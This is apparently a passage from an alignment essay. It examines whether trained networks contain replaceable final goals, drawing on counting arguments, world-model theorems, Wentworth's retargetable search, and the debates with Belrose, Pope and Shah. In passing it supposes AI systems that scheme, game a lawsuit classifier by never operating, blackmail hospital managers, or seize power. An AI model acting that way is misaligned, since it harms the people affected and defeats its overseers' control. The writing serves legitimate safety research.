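Belrose and Pope use Millidge's argument as a reason to doubt that trained networks contain goal slots. But a structure's inefficiency can only keep training from producing it if the inefficiency affects training. The number of weights is usually fixed before training starts, so storing facts about the mail doesn't lower a coffee agent's score unless those facts take up room it needs for fetching coffee or slow down its learning. A large network may have plenty of unused room.

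A more basic reason for the coffee agent not to learn about the mail is that doing so doesn't improve its score. Training favours a replaceable goal only if replaceability improves the score, which it does when the goal keeps changing. An agent that learned a separate policy for each of a thousand goals would have to learn the layout of the building a thousand times, whereas one set of predictions could serve for all of them.

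Barreto and colleagues tested this with an agent that moved through four rooms picking up objects. The worth of each kind of object changed 250 times. The agent with successor features collected more than twice as much reward as one that reused whole policies from earlier tasks, which did about twice as well as an ordinary model-free learner. Under these conditions, separating the goal from the rest of the agent was the more efficient solution. John Wentworth argues more generally, based on compression, that training on varied goals favours a reusable search process.

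Language models train on a huge variety of tasks, which favors learning general methods for carrying out whatever the prompt asks. In the discussion under Millidge's post, one reader suggests that these models are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have. That would give them much of the flexibility that Millidge considers resource-intensive.

However, the goals that change in all these cases are assignments. The designers provided an input for them, such as w, z, a picture or a prompt, and changed its content thousands of times during training. The goal count concerns the model's reason for carrying out its assignments. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately replace that reason and then reward the model for working just as well with the new one. A model whose final goal was to make paperclips throughout training would gain nothing from being able to adopt staples as its final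 goal instead. Varied tasks are therefore good evidence that a model can reuse its reasoning for different assignments, but much weaker evidence that its own final goal is easy to replace.

A model that can pursue any task described to it could also hold its final goal as a description. A slot for final goals would then require little extra machinery, since the model would already have most of what it needs. This is a reasonable guess about how such a model might develop, but its motives might instead form as habits and preferences that work without the machinery for following instructions.

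### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This holds even for an agent that trained without a world model and does no explicit planning. The result concerns the general-reasoning part of the goal-slot picture.

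The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent can see everything in it, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions available. The agent takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

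Richens and colleagues extract the world model by offering the agent choices and watching its first action. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and closes again by itself. We ask the agent either to press a green button and then see the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or to press a red button and then see it open more than six times. The agent can't affect the door, so it can only choose the more likely outcome. The chance of more than six openings is 65%, so it presses red. If we change the number from six to seven, the chance of more than seven openings is only 38%, so it presses green. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten without asking the agent for a prediction.

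With more pushes the switching point gives a finer estimate, which is why longer goals reveal more. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time, and an agent at least half as successful as the best possible one, goals of depth 101 give an error of no more than 0.1, and goals of depth 10,001 lower that limit to 0.01. These limits don't apply to an agent that only has to bring about an immediate result. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not reveal any of the probabilities.

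They also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent broke the theorem's assumptions, because it failed completely at some goals of every depth. They still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

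The theorem supports one part of Carlsmith's picture. The knowledge an agent acquires in pursuing many long-term goals must extend beyond those goals, because someone could extract the agent's model of the environment and use it to plan for a quite different goal there. A language model that can carry out a wide range of long tasks therefore probably knows much of what it would need to make paperclips, whether or not it has that goal.

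But the theorem doesn't show that a goal occupies a separate part of the agent. It assumes that the agent receives its goal as an input, so it can't be evidence that training creates a place for one. It doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed goal, like the one that fetches coffee. The proof also uses only the agent's choices, not how it produces them. An enormous table listing the right action for every combination of goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and we could extract a world model from it with the same questions about the door. Yet each goal would have its own set of entries, with no shared reasoning behind them. Richens and colleagues make the related point that they have proved the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

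## Whether training produces a search process that accepts any goal

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that training will tend to produce a single planning process that works for many goals. Such a process is much smaller than a table listing every action, which would need far more storage than any network has. Like Carlsmith, Wentworth starts from people's ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. His example is a man called Benito, who over a couple of years had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad in time for Christmas and write moderation rules for a website. Benito managed reasonably well, although he did most of these things only once.

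Wentworth calls the planning part of this ability *general-purpose search*. It takes a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan for achieving it. It is *retargetable*, meaning the same process returns a different plan if given a different goal. It doesn't have to solve every problem, and he treats other abilities, such as gathering information and carrying out the plan, as separate. A model with such a process would have much of what a goal slot requires. But the process might receive only temporary goals, while the model's final goal is held somewhere else, or in no particular place.

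### From compactness to retargetable search

Wentworth's argument has four premises:

1. Training favours compact solutions, which need few weights.
2. Varied tasks reward general methods over specialised ones.
3. Hard problems break into subproblems, so it is useful to have a search that can call itself with new goals.
4. Good heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, so one search can be efficient for many goals.

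He concludes that we should expect training to produce a retargetable search if the tasks are varied enough and the network can represent one.

Compact solutions are expected because they leave more of the network free to vary. In a network with six weights that can each take ten values, a solution that requires particular values for only two weights leaves the other four free, so 10<sup>4</sup> settings implement it. If a solution requires particular values for four weights, only 10<sup>2</sup> settings do. A process that picked a working network at random would find the first solution a hundred times as often as the second. Hubinger and colleagues had already used compactness to argue that training might produce optimizers. *Searching for Search* (2022) gives the example of a chess program that finds good opening moves by looking ahead, which could be much shorter than a book listing them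 all.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis added a more direct reason to expect general methods. Agents keep facing new situations, for which they can't have memorised the right response. If mistakes are fatal, they have to be able to work out what to do on the spot. Similarly, a machine learning model gains little from memorising answers when developers don't repeat training examples. Wentworth agreed that this was an important point his argument had left out.

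However, a system can cope with new situations without being able to accept new goals. A robot that fetches coffee in one unfamiliar building after another has to plan a new route each time, but its goal is always to fetch coffee. This is why the premise about subproblems matters. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finding program looks for ways to get from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento. Finding a way to Sacramento is a route-finding problem with a different destination. A program that accepts any destination can solve it by calling itself, whereas a program that only finds routes to Seattle would need a separate method for Sacramento. The coffee robot may also face subproblems with different goals, such as finding a key and then a lift.

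Even an agent with one unchanging final goal therefore has a use for a search that accepts many goals. But the argument explains only why a search would accept subgoals. The subgoals still have to serve some final goal, which could come from a single stored description or from a shifting mixture of habits and desires.

### Heuristics that work for many goals

No useful search can try every possible plan, so it needs heuristics to decide which ones to consider. A heuristic that helps with one goal may be useless for another, which seems to threaten the idea of a search process that accepts any goal. Wentworth replies that there are general ways to produce heuristics, and that the best understood is *problem relaxation*. This means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution as a guide to the original problem.

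In a maze, the constraints to ignore are the walls. Without them, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. Suppose a program exploring the maze has reached two junctions. Junction A is 12 metres from the start along the path and 5 metres from the exit in a straight line. Junction B is 6 metres from the start and 15 metres from the exit. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm, adds the two numbers for each junction, which gives 17 for A and 21 for B, so it explores from A first. If A leads only to dead ends, it goes back to B. The straight-line distance is often shorter than the actual remaining route but never longer, because walls can't make a route shorter. This guarantees that A* finds the shortest path.

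If someone moves the exit, the program measures distances to the new exit and otherwise works as before. People seem to use the same method. Someone with a full diary who needs groceries might first look for a free hour, ignoring everything else. Then they pick a shop near wherever they will be, and perhaps move the trip to the end of the day so the frozen food doesn't melt.

Looking for a free hour first also helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, but it would be a poor rule for someone with plenty of time. Wentworth thinks this is typical, and that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. One reason is that the same few constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, limit most plans in a given environment. An agent can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, such as how to get to the airport, and reuse them for many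 purposes.

Chess programs are an awkward case for this premise. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), a companion post by Wentworth, one reader pointed to Stockfish, a leading chess program. It looks ahead through possible moves, and it could look for almost any outcome in the same way. But much of its strength comes from very specialised methods of judging whether a position is likely to lead to a win. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible, these would be no use for telling which moves to examine. Its tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces would be useless too, and someone would have to compute new ones. (A clearer version of the goal would be to finish with as many pawns as possible, since a player starts with eight and can't gain more.)

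The same reader argued that specialised heuristics tend to multiply the speed of a search rather than add a little to it, so general methods may be unable to compete. Another replied that AIs this specialised won't be the general ones that pose most of the danger. This is a fair answer to the claim that training will produce only specialists, but a general AI could still be better at some tasks than others. As the first reader pointed out, people are general too, yet they seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go.

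Chess is also unusually narrow, and a single goal has shaped every shortcut. A model that has to write software, answer medical questions and plan journeys would gain more from shortcuts that serve many purposes. Such a model would probably accept new goals without being rebuilt, but pursue some of them badly. That would satisfy the fifth condition for a goal slot, that the engine stays the same, but not the fourth, that it works equally well for each goal.

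### Does gradient descent favour short programs?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) gives the most detailed criticism of the premise about compactness. A common measure of a program's complexity is its length, regardless of how long it takes to run. By this measure, one of the best ways to sort a pack of cards is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which would take about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> shuffles on average. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov thinks this habit makes us expect search where SGD wouldn't produce it.

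SGD adjusts a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 steps in sequence and 100 million multiplications in each. Any computation used to compare plans can't also be used to improve the direct response to the situation. The most accurate network that fits these limits might well be a loose collection of heuristics, even if a search would be much shorter to write down. Millidge's argument about the drawbacks of keeping goals separate also supports this view.

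Vendrov also questioned the argument about free weights. As he understands it, large networks generalise well because SGD finds solutions with small weights, especially when developers use weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A solution with small weights doesn't necessarily have a short description. If most of the weights in OpenAI's GPT-3 were free to vary, he argued, people should have been able to compress it to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but they could only roughly halve it before its performance fell dramatically.

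Lucius Bushnaq replied that the freedom might lie in combinations of weights, so that many combinations didn't matter even though no individual weight could be deleted. He also described calculations suggesting that a network tolerates more variation in its weights if it uses fewer independent features. In that case, small weights and simplicity might go together after all, although he hadn't yet formalized the connection. Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, but they trained on far more data, so we can't infer from them how much of GPT-3 was dispensable.

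Vendrov accepted from the start that search might develop where there are no shortcuts, for example in an agent that has to solve a new random maze every time. After reading about problem relaxation, he became much more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the extra computation.

Part of this disagreement was about what counts as search. Vendrov calls a process search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before choosing one. By this standard people don't search much, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on analogies and abstractions. Wentworth calls a process search if it can solve a wide range of problems, however it does so. A critic objected that this definition would cover even a lookup table, and Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

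Wentworth's definition is more useful for the question of goal slots. Even if SGD avoids searches that take a lot of computation, as Vendrov argues, it could still produce a fast policy that accepts new goals, like the one in *INTACT*.

### Networks that cannot call themselves

A search can only call itself if the network can run the same computation again. The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can't do this within a single pass. Information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer usually has its own weights. A transformer that needs the same procedure at three successive stages therefore has to learn it three times, whereas an ordinary program can define it once and reuse it.

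Vendrov therefore accepted that subproblems favour search in networks that can loop, but not in transformers. *Searching for Search* makes the same point about a procedure for evaluating plans, since a transformer would need a separate copy for every stage at which it used the procedure. The copies take up weights, so a recursive search in a transformer is much less compact than the written algorithm suggests. The number of layers also limits how many reasoning steps the network can do in one pass.

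Wentworth came to share some of this doubt. In a 2024 exchange about Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments, he wrote, with low confidence, that he was "pretty skeptical" that internal general-purpose search is compressive in current architectures. This was one reason he expected most of the extreme risk from AI to come from importantly different future designs. He also said that nobody understood search or the tendencies of neural networks well enough to formalize his compression argument. His opponent went further and called much of the talk about internal search incoherent.

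In the same exchange, Wentworth noted that language models can do a kind of search outside the network by writing out their thoughts as a person might. Each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the same weights run repeatedly. This lets it write down a subproblem, solve it and return to the main problem. He said in 2024 that agents built this way didn't work very well, but they now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

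This largely removes the objection that transformers can't loop, at least for reasoning they write down. It also strengthens the compactness argument, since one set of weights can serve every subproblem. But the goals in this kind of search are pieces of text, and the model's reason for pursuing any of them may not be written anywhere.

A newer objection is that SGD moves through a series of nearby networks, while arguments about compactness often treat training as if it compared all possible networks. In the discussion under Wentworth's *The Plan – 2025 Update*, one commenter considered a solution with 1,000 parts that does nothing useful until every part is in place. The number of steps needed to find it would grow roughly like e<sup>1000c</sup>, where c is a constant that depends on the training method. If SGD could instead learn the solution in pieces that each improved the score, and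 the largest piece had 50 parts, the number of steps would grow like e<sup>50c</sup>. With c = 0.1, for illustration, the first number is about 10<sup>43</sup> and the second about 150. The commenter stressed that these were rough guesses.

Training might therefore fail to produce a compact search process if that process is useful only when complete. But looking one step ahead is better than not looking ahead, so a network might learn to search gradually. It is less clear whether a partly formed mechanism for accepting arbitrary goals would improve the training score.

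### Just Retarget the Search

If a model did contain a retargetable search, developers might be able to change its goal directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network represent and do, and it has three steps:

1. Find the model's own concept of what the developers want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions.
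2. Find the search process.
3. Set that concept as the goal of the search.

With good enough tools, this strategy would solve inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model pursue the goal its developers chose. Wentworth still had the strategy in his plan at the end of 2025.

The strategy assumes that the model contains both a retargetable search and a suitable concept to aim it at. Wentworth expects the model to have the concept because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that a wide variety of minds learning from the same environment will form roughly the same concepts. His standard example is a gas in a box. Its particles collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, an observer can usefully know only the gas's total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. This would be true for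 a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all have reason to use the same summary.

Human values may be less natural than the energy of a gas. Another commenter on the 2025 plan argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them and may not come naturally to an AI. But an AI that learns from human writing has to predict what people find funny, so it could form the concept without having a sense of humour. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that the user's intentions would be easier to find in a model than human values as a whole.

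Sharing concepts also doesn't mean sharing goals. Two chess players can have the same idea of a safe king while each tries to attack the other's. The hypothesis makes it more likely that a model has a concept of what its users want, but it gives no reason to think the model has that as a goal.

*The Plan – 2023 Version* presents translation between a network's concepts and ours as the main obstacle. Researchers tend to assume that a network represents things in single neurons, or in particular patterns of activity, and then find that each of these units stands for several unrelated things. Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, cites a method for editing facts in language models that could change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model described the tower as being in Rome, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. If a concept is scattered around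 the network like this, it is unclear what developers should connect the search to.

Even if both assumptions hold, the developers have to choose the right target, and the strategy doesn't help them do that. Wentworth wouldn't want to rely on it for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The developers would probably have to start redirecting the search during training, while it was only partly formed, or the model might become dangerous before they redirected it. The model's concepts might also change as it learned more.

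Wentworth suggests that a model without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous. That follows only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search.

### A model that calls a search, or one that is a search

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks the systems we care about probably won't contain a search process that accepts any goal. He gives the idea a low prior probability because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he finds the arguments for it fairly weak. He also prefers strategies that still have some value when interpretability tools are poor. Retargeting a search is impossible until someone can find both the search and the right concept, but in a debate between two AIs, even limited tools might let one show that the other was thinking about making pathogens.

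His other objection is that a model that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposes the plans. If we ask a travel agent who knows only beach resorts for the best skiing holiday, the agent can only pick the beach resort that suits skiing best. Wentworth replied that an efficient search wouldn't generate plans blindly and then check them. It would use the new goal from the beginning, by relaxing the problem and breaking it up, as A* does.

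To find out where they disagreed, Shah described two kinds of model. The first is itself a search process, with a picture of the world, a set of possible actions and a goal, and everything it does comes from looking for plans that achieve that goal. The second calls a search process as one of its parts. Another part of the model determines what needs doing, passes a problem to the search and acts on the answer.

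Shah thought that redirection would be difficult in both cases. If the model is a search, it has only ever had one goal, so SGD is likely to fill it with heuristics that suit only that goal, and those heuristics would remain after the goal was changed. If the model calls a search, the search may be easy to redirect, but the important decisions happen in the part of the model that chooses which problems to give it.

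Wentworth said he was picturing a model that calls a search, though the search would do much of the work of choosing subgoals. Shah then asked how the proposal was supposed to work. If developers could replace the part that aims the search with a fixed concept of human values without crippling the model, why hadn't SGD already put a fixed concept of reward there?

Wentworth answered that developers should change only the goal of the "outermost call" and let the search keep setting its own subgoals. Suppose a model is trying to carry out its user's wishes by organising a conference. Its search calls itself to find a venue, and again to find a train to the venue. If developers changed the goal of every call to "do what the user wants", the model could no longer look for a train.

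Shah accepted that a trained model could have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason the strategy would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role. *Searching for Goals*, an investigation of one trained agent, found at least partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-range planning.

The outermost call is the part of Wentworth's proposal closest to Carlsmith's goal slot, and the part his argument supports least. The need to solve subproblems explains why the inner calls accept different goals, but not why the top goal would come from one stable place. A model could start a new search whenever a habit, an instruction or a passing impulse gave it a reason to. Shah's question is still a good one for such a model, because there would be no single goal at the top to replace.

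### Whether it would work on a person

Shah and Wentworth also discussed whether someone with perfect tools could redirect an adult human. Shah expected that they could not. Wentworth thought it would basically be possible, because people readily take on new tasks, but that the result would be very unlike a normal person. He thought people spend most of their time acting on stored habits and often don't know what to aim their search at, whereas someone whose search had a fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly.

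In the discussion of the 2025 plan, one commenter thought that, after perhaps a century of research, an editor might be able to make a person work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes. The person would be in much the same state as someone who had simply decided to try it, but their habits, principles and relationships would soon take over again. The ten-minute case would therefore not show that a final goal is replaceable, which is a much bolder claim.

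Another commenter was more hopeful, and argued that when we imagine having completely different goals, our plans for them are almost as good as our plans for our real goals. An edit that started this kind of thinking and kept it going indefinitely would already redirect a lot of intelligence.

The first commenter replied by imagining a clever person who spends 50 years alone on a well-supplied island, and asked whether a small edit at the start could keep them working on one problem in number theory for much of that time. Sooner or later the person would wonder why they were doing it. The editor couldn't simply remove their ability to ask, because solving a hard problem depends on being free to ask which questions are worth pursuing. The editor could implant a false memory of a promised reward, but if a believable arrangement like that were possible, it might be simpler to set it up and really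 pay the reward. After several hours of thought, the commenter was a little more optimistic but still thought such an edit looked extremely difficult.

This exchange weakens the case for a goal slot more than Benito's list of jobs supports it. Those jobs were only assignments, and so are the goals we imagine having. The island case is about a final goal, which the person has to keep through years of questioning it. An AI could be built more simply than a person, but one that did original research over long periods would need the same freedom to question what it was working on.

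### What a redirected model would lose

The reader who raised the example of Stockfish was mainly worried about competition. A model given a new goal would keep its general abilities but lose the benefit of every shortcut that suited its old goal. It might have a concept of human values and still be poor at predicting how its actions would affect those values over the long run, because training had never required that. If other developers didn't redirect their models, the redirected one could fall behind.

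One reply was that a redirected AI doesn't have to be as good at its new goal as it was at the old one. If developers had tools this powerful, they could probably redirect all the AIs that mattered, and these would pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The first reader thought even moderate competition would be a serious problem. The redirected AI's disadvantage might resemble having to use support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, while everyone else had SGD, more than it resembled being ten times slower.

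Developers might also avoid the loss by reading the target of a search instead of changing it. Another participant in the discussion suggested that if developers found the wrong target, they could train the model again with different settings until a search formed with the right one. The model would then develop its shortcuts for the goal it was going to keep. Repeated training would be expensive, but developers might not need to complete each run, because they could stop and check as soon as a search with a stable target appeared.

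## Whether goals explain a network's behaviour or only describe it

Redirecting a model by editing its goal makes sense only if the goal is something inside the model that produces its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think this has things backwards. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they argue that a network learns ways of behaving, and that people then describe some of these as the pursuit of a goal. Their argument against the goal count has roughly these steps:

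1. The count moves from "most of the goals that would earn a high score lead to scheming" to "training will probably produce a schemer". This relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them.
2. The principle contradicts itself unless we limit what we apply it to. The most plausible limit allows only variables that explain the others.
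3. A model's goal could be such a variable only if it explained the model's behaviour.
4. It doesn't. Training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, and even an explicit inner objective might not be the goal that the model's behaviour serves.
5. The goal count therefore gives us no reason to expect schemers.

They call the view that an inner goal explains behaviour *goal realism*. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that respond to particular circumstances, and an observer may find it convenient to sum them up as a goal. A self-aware network might even describe itself this way, but it would be describing behaviour it already had.

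Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback. Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, which they think defeats the counting argument whatever goals are. They also attacked goal realism so that nobody could rescue the argument with a restricted version of the principle. Belrose added that they hadn't meant to deny that "having goals" will be a good description of some AIs.

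### Where to spread probability evenly

The principle of indifference can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are described, as in the example of Bob's restaurants and cuisines. Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends a restricted version of the principle, gives a numerical example in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). Sue took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is one-half. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and she took less than an hour and a half if she averaged more than about 67. If every speed is equally likely, the probability is two-thirds.

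Huemer's solution is to spread probability evenly only at the most basic level of explanation. Sue's speed determines how long the trip takes, so probability should be spread evenly over speeds, which gives the right answer of two-thirds. Similarly, suppose someone draws a marble that could be red, blue or green, then switches a lamp on if it is red and off if it isn't. The lamp can be on or off, but the marble's colour determines which, so the chance that it is on is a third.

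Belrose and Pope use this restriction to explain how someone could count goals without also counting behaviours. Counting behaviours clearly fails. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, even though almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers for the other pairs. Someone could accept this and still count goals if goals were like the marble and behaviour were like the lamp. A goal slot would seem to give a model this structure, since changing the slot's content would change what the model does in many different situations.

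But a goal slot wouldn't be enough, because Huemer's rule calls for the most basic level, and a slot's content has causes of its own, including the network's initial weights, its training data and its rewards. In another of his examples, which is a closer match, someone has made an artificial brain and put it in one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. The physical state determines the feeling, so we should count physical states, which puts the chance of pain at 2.5%, rather than count the three kinds of feeling, which would put it at a third. By the same reasoning, we should count settings of a network's weights, or whatever produced them, even if every setting stored a goal in a clearly marked place.

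The third premise therefore concedes more to the goal count than it needs to, since even a goal that really explained a model's behaviour wouldn't be basic enough to be counted. Wentworth also thought that neither goal realism nor goal reductionism would justify using the principle.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares counting goals to drawing a map. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and reducing complicated minds to their goals can distort proportions in the same way. In the discussion, one reader imagined AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, with a "value-function slot" that someone fills with random bits, with shorter strings more likely, and was sure this would almost never produce any particular elaborate goal. The post's writer replied that there is no uniquely correct way to encode goals as bits, and that AIXI is only one way to think about an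 intelligent network.

The reader then proposed counting all the weight settings of an enormous network. The writer thought this was a more reasonable starting point, but compared it to counting DNA sequences. Of all the sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces animals with legs quite reliably. So even a count at this more basic level can mislead us if we don't know what the selection process favours. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the writer thinks counts provide some evidence, though weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

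Carlsmith instead objected that Belrose and Pope offered nothing to replace the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to spread our suspicion fairly evenly, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make each outcome equally likely. He also saw little reason to accept Huemer's restriction. But he agreed that good evidence about what SGD favours would matter much more than any count.

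### Training a network as a whole

Belrose and Pope argue that goal slots are unlikely because engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by joining separately trained, reusable modules. They also rely on Millidge's argument that keeping goals separate takes a lot of resources.

Wentworth replied that a system can develop modules even when nobody trains them separately. Evolution also works end to end, selecting for whole organisms that survive and reproduce, yet organisms are very modular. For example, a surgeon can transplant a heart from one person to another, and it will keep pumping blood.

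This shows that end-to-end training does not imply a network without modules, but it only slightly supports the goal slot. A heart does one job that every human body needs, whereas a goal slot would have to hold many different goals and redirect the rest of the system whenever the goal changed. Organisms offer no clear example of a part that does this for final goals.

Belrose answered that modularity was too vague to be useful for alignment or interpretability, but offered to consider a good definition. Belrose also thought "search" was too vague. Wentworth had no formal definition of either, but replied that good definitions might still exist and that lacking them didn't show the ideas were confused, since every science began by studying things it couldn't yet define formally.

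If modularity is too vague to support a prediction, Belrose and Pope can't confidently predict its absence either. But researchers can test for a goal slot without a general theory of modules, by editing part of a network and seeing what changes.

### A planner that doesn't really avoid lawsuits

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might be irrelevant even if training produced one. They imagine a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes several plans, a classifier trained on past plans estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The system fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it searches for plans that do well on an explicit objective.

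But the system wouldn't behave as if it were determined to avoid lawsuits. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier's score to evidence that shifts the language model's initial expectations about plans. If the language model proposed only a few plans, the system would choose a fairly normal operation that looked a little safer than the others. With enough proposals, it would find plans that exploited quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

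Belrose and Pope don't think considering more proposals would lead the system to scheme, for example by blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. This is because the classifier has learned simple features that distinguish risky plans from safe ones in its training data, and a plan could score even better by replacing the blackmail with more cleaning and checking. They acknowledge that a real inner optimizer would be more sophisticated than this, but they expect it to work in a broadly similar way.

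Wentworth mostly agreed. He took the example to be about what an inner symbol refers to, since a part we label "lawsuit risk" might not correspond neatly to anything in the world. But he expected SGD, like evolution and ordinary learning, to push inner goals towards a rough match with real features of the world.

The hospital planner is quite close to having a goal slot. The classifier is an identifiable part, and the hospital could replace it with one that estimates recovery time and leave the language model unchanged. But the slot contains something like "choose plans that this classifier scores as safe" rather than the goal of avoiding lawsuits. The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from the name of one of its parts, but it doesn't show that the part is irrelevant.

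The planner is also harmless partly because its classifier evaluates the text of a plan, whereas the warehouse robot described earlier predicts a plan's results and scores those. A planner that could accurately predict future lawsuits might identify cancelling all surgery as the best way to prevent them, and then search for ways to bring that about. Belrose and Pope could fairly ask why training would produce an inner scoring system that stayed accurate for plans so unlike those it learned from, since the classifiers that people train deliberately don't stay accurate on such unfamiliar inputs.

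### What a frog is snapping at

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog is aiming at flies or at black dots. Where black dots are nearly always flies, a frog aiming at either would catch equally many flies, so natural selection couldn't favour one aim over the other. Fodor thought there must be a definite answer, and he concluded that the theory of natural selection was defective.

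Belrose and Pope see this as an example of what goal realism leads to. Fodor's frogs are like Carlsmith's models that want either gold coins or gold things in general. If evolution had to give each frog one precise inner goal, its task would be impossible, and so would the task of training an AI to care about the right thing rather than a proxy.

Belrose and Pope take their answer from the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who reverses Fodor's argument by keeping the theory of natural selection and giving up the assumption that the state of a frog's brain has one precise content. On his account, selection only removes traits that do badly enough. Two genes side by side on a chromosome will usually survive or disappear together, even if only one is useful, until something separates them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the task of evolution and SGD is much easier than Fodor supposed, because they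 only need to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet.

Wentworth called this last point correct but "very incomplete" as a response to Fodor. It is also incomplete as a response to worries about scheming, which concern situations that training didn't include, such as a real opportunity to seize power. If flies and black dots stop occurring together, a frog will snap at the flies, the dots or both, whether or not we call either its goal.

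Philosophers have also proposed less drastic answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a standard reply to Fodor, that selection depends on causes. A heart makes a thumping noise whenever it pumps blood, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. This doesn't completely settle the case of the frog, since detecting small dark things and swallowing food both helped frogs survive.

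Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, rather than food, because it responds to size, darkness and movement but can't detect whether something is nutritious. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. On Neander's account, its visual system misrepresents them.

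Although her account is about what a frog sees rather than what it wants, it shows that an inner state can have fairly definite content and help explain behaviour without that content being as precise as Fodor demanded. The content is also a proxy for food, as someone worried about goal misgeneralization would expect. One can therefore accept that selection leaves goals somewhat vague and still think that they are inside the system and cause what it does.

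### Reducing a goal to a mechanism

Networks could have goal slots even if reductionism is right. Belrose and Pope suggest that anyone who accepts reductionism in general should also accept it about goals. But Wentworth points out that a goal could reduce to a mechanism inside a system rather than to a pattern in its behaviour. For example, the destination in a route planner is only a state of computer memory, but it explains why the planned route turns left.

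Belrose and Pope had partly anticipated this reply. They argued that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible situation, because a difference in goals that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. Philosophers say that goals *supervene* on behaviour in this sense, and they often treat what a thing supervenes on as more basic than the thing itself. Belrose and Pope added that a goal might not depend on the state of the brain alone, since a change in someone's surroundings could change what their goal is about. Wentworth thought the argument was decent but didn't accept it.

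In a room at 20.5 degrees, raising a thermostat's setting from 20 to 21 degrees turns the heater on. The setting can't change without changing the heater's behaviour in some possible room, so it supervenes on behaviour in Belrose and Pope's sense. But the setting causes the behaviour, not the other way round. Huemer treats causes as more basic than their effects, so his rule would also make the setting more basic than the behaviour.

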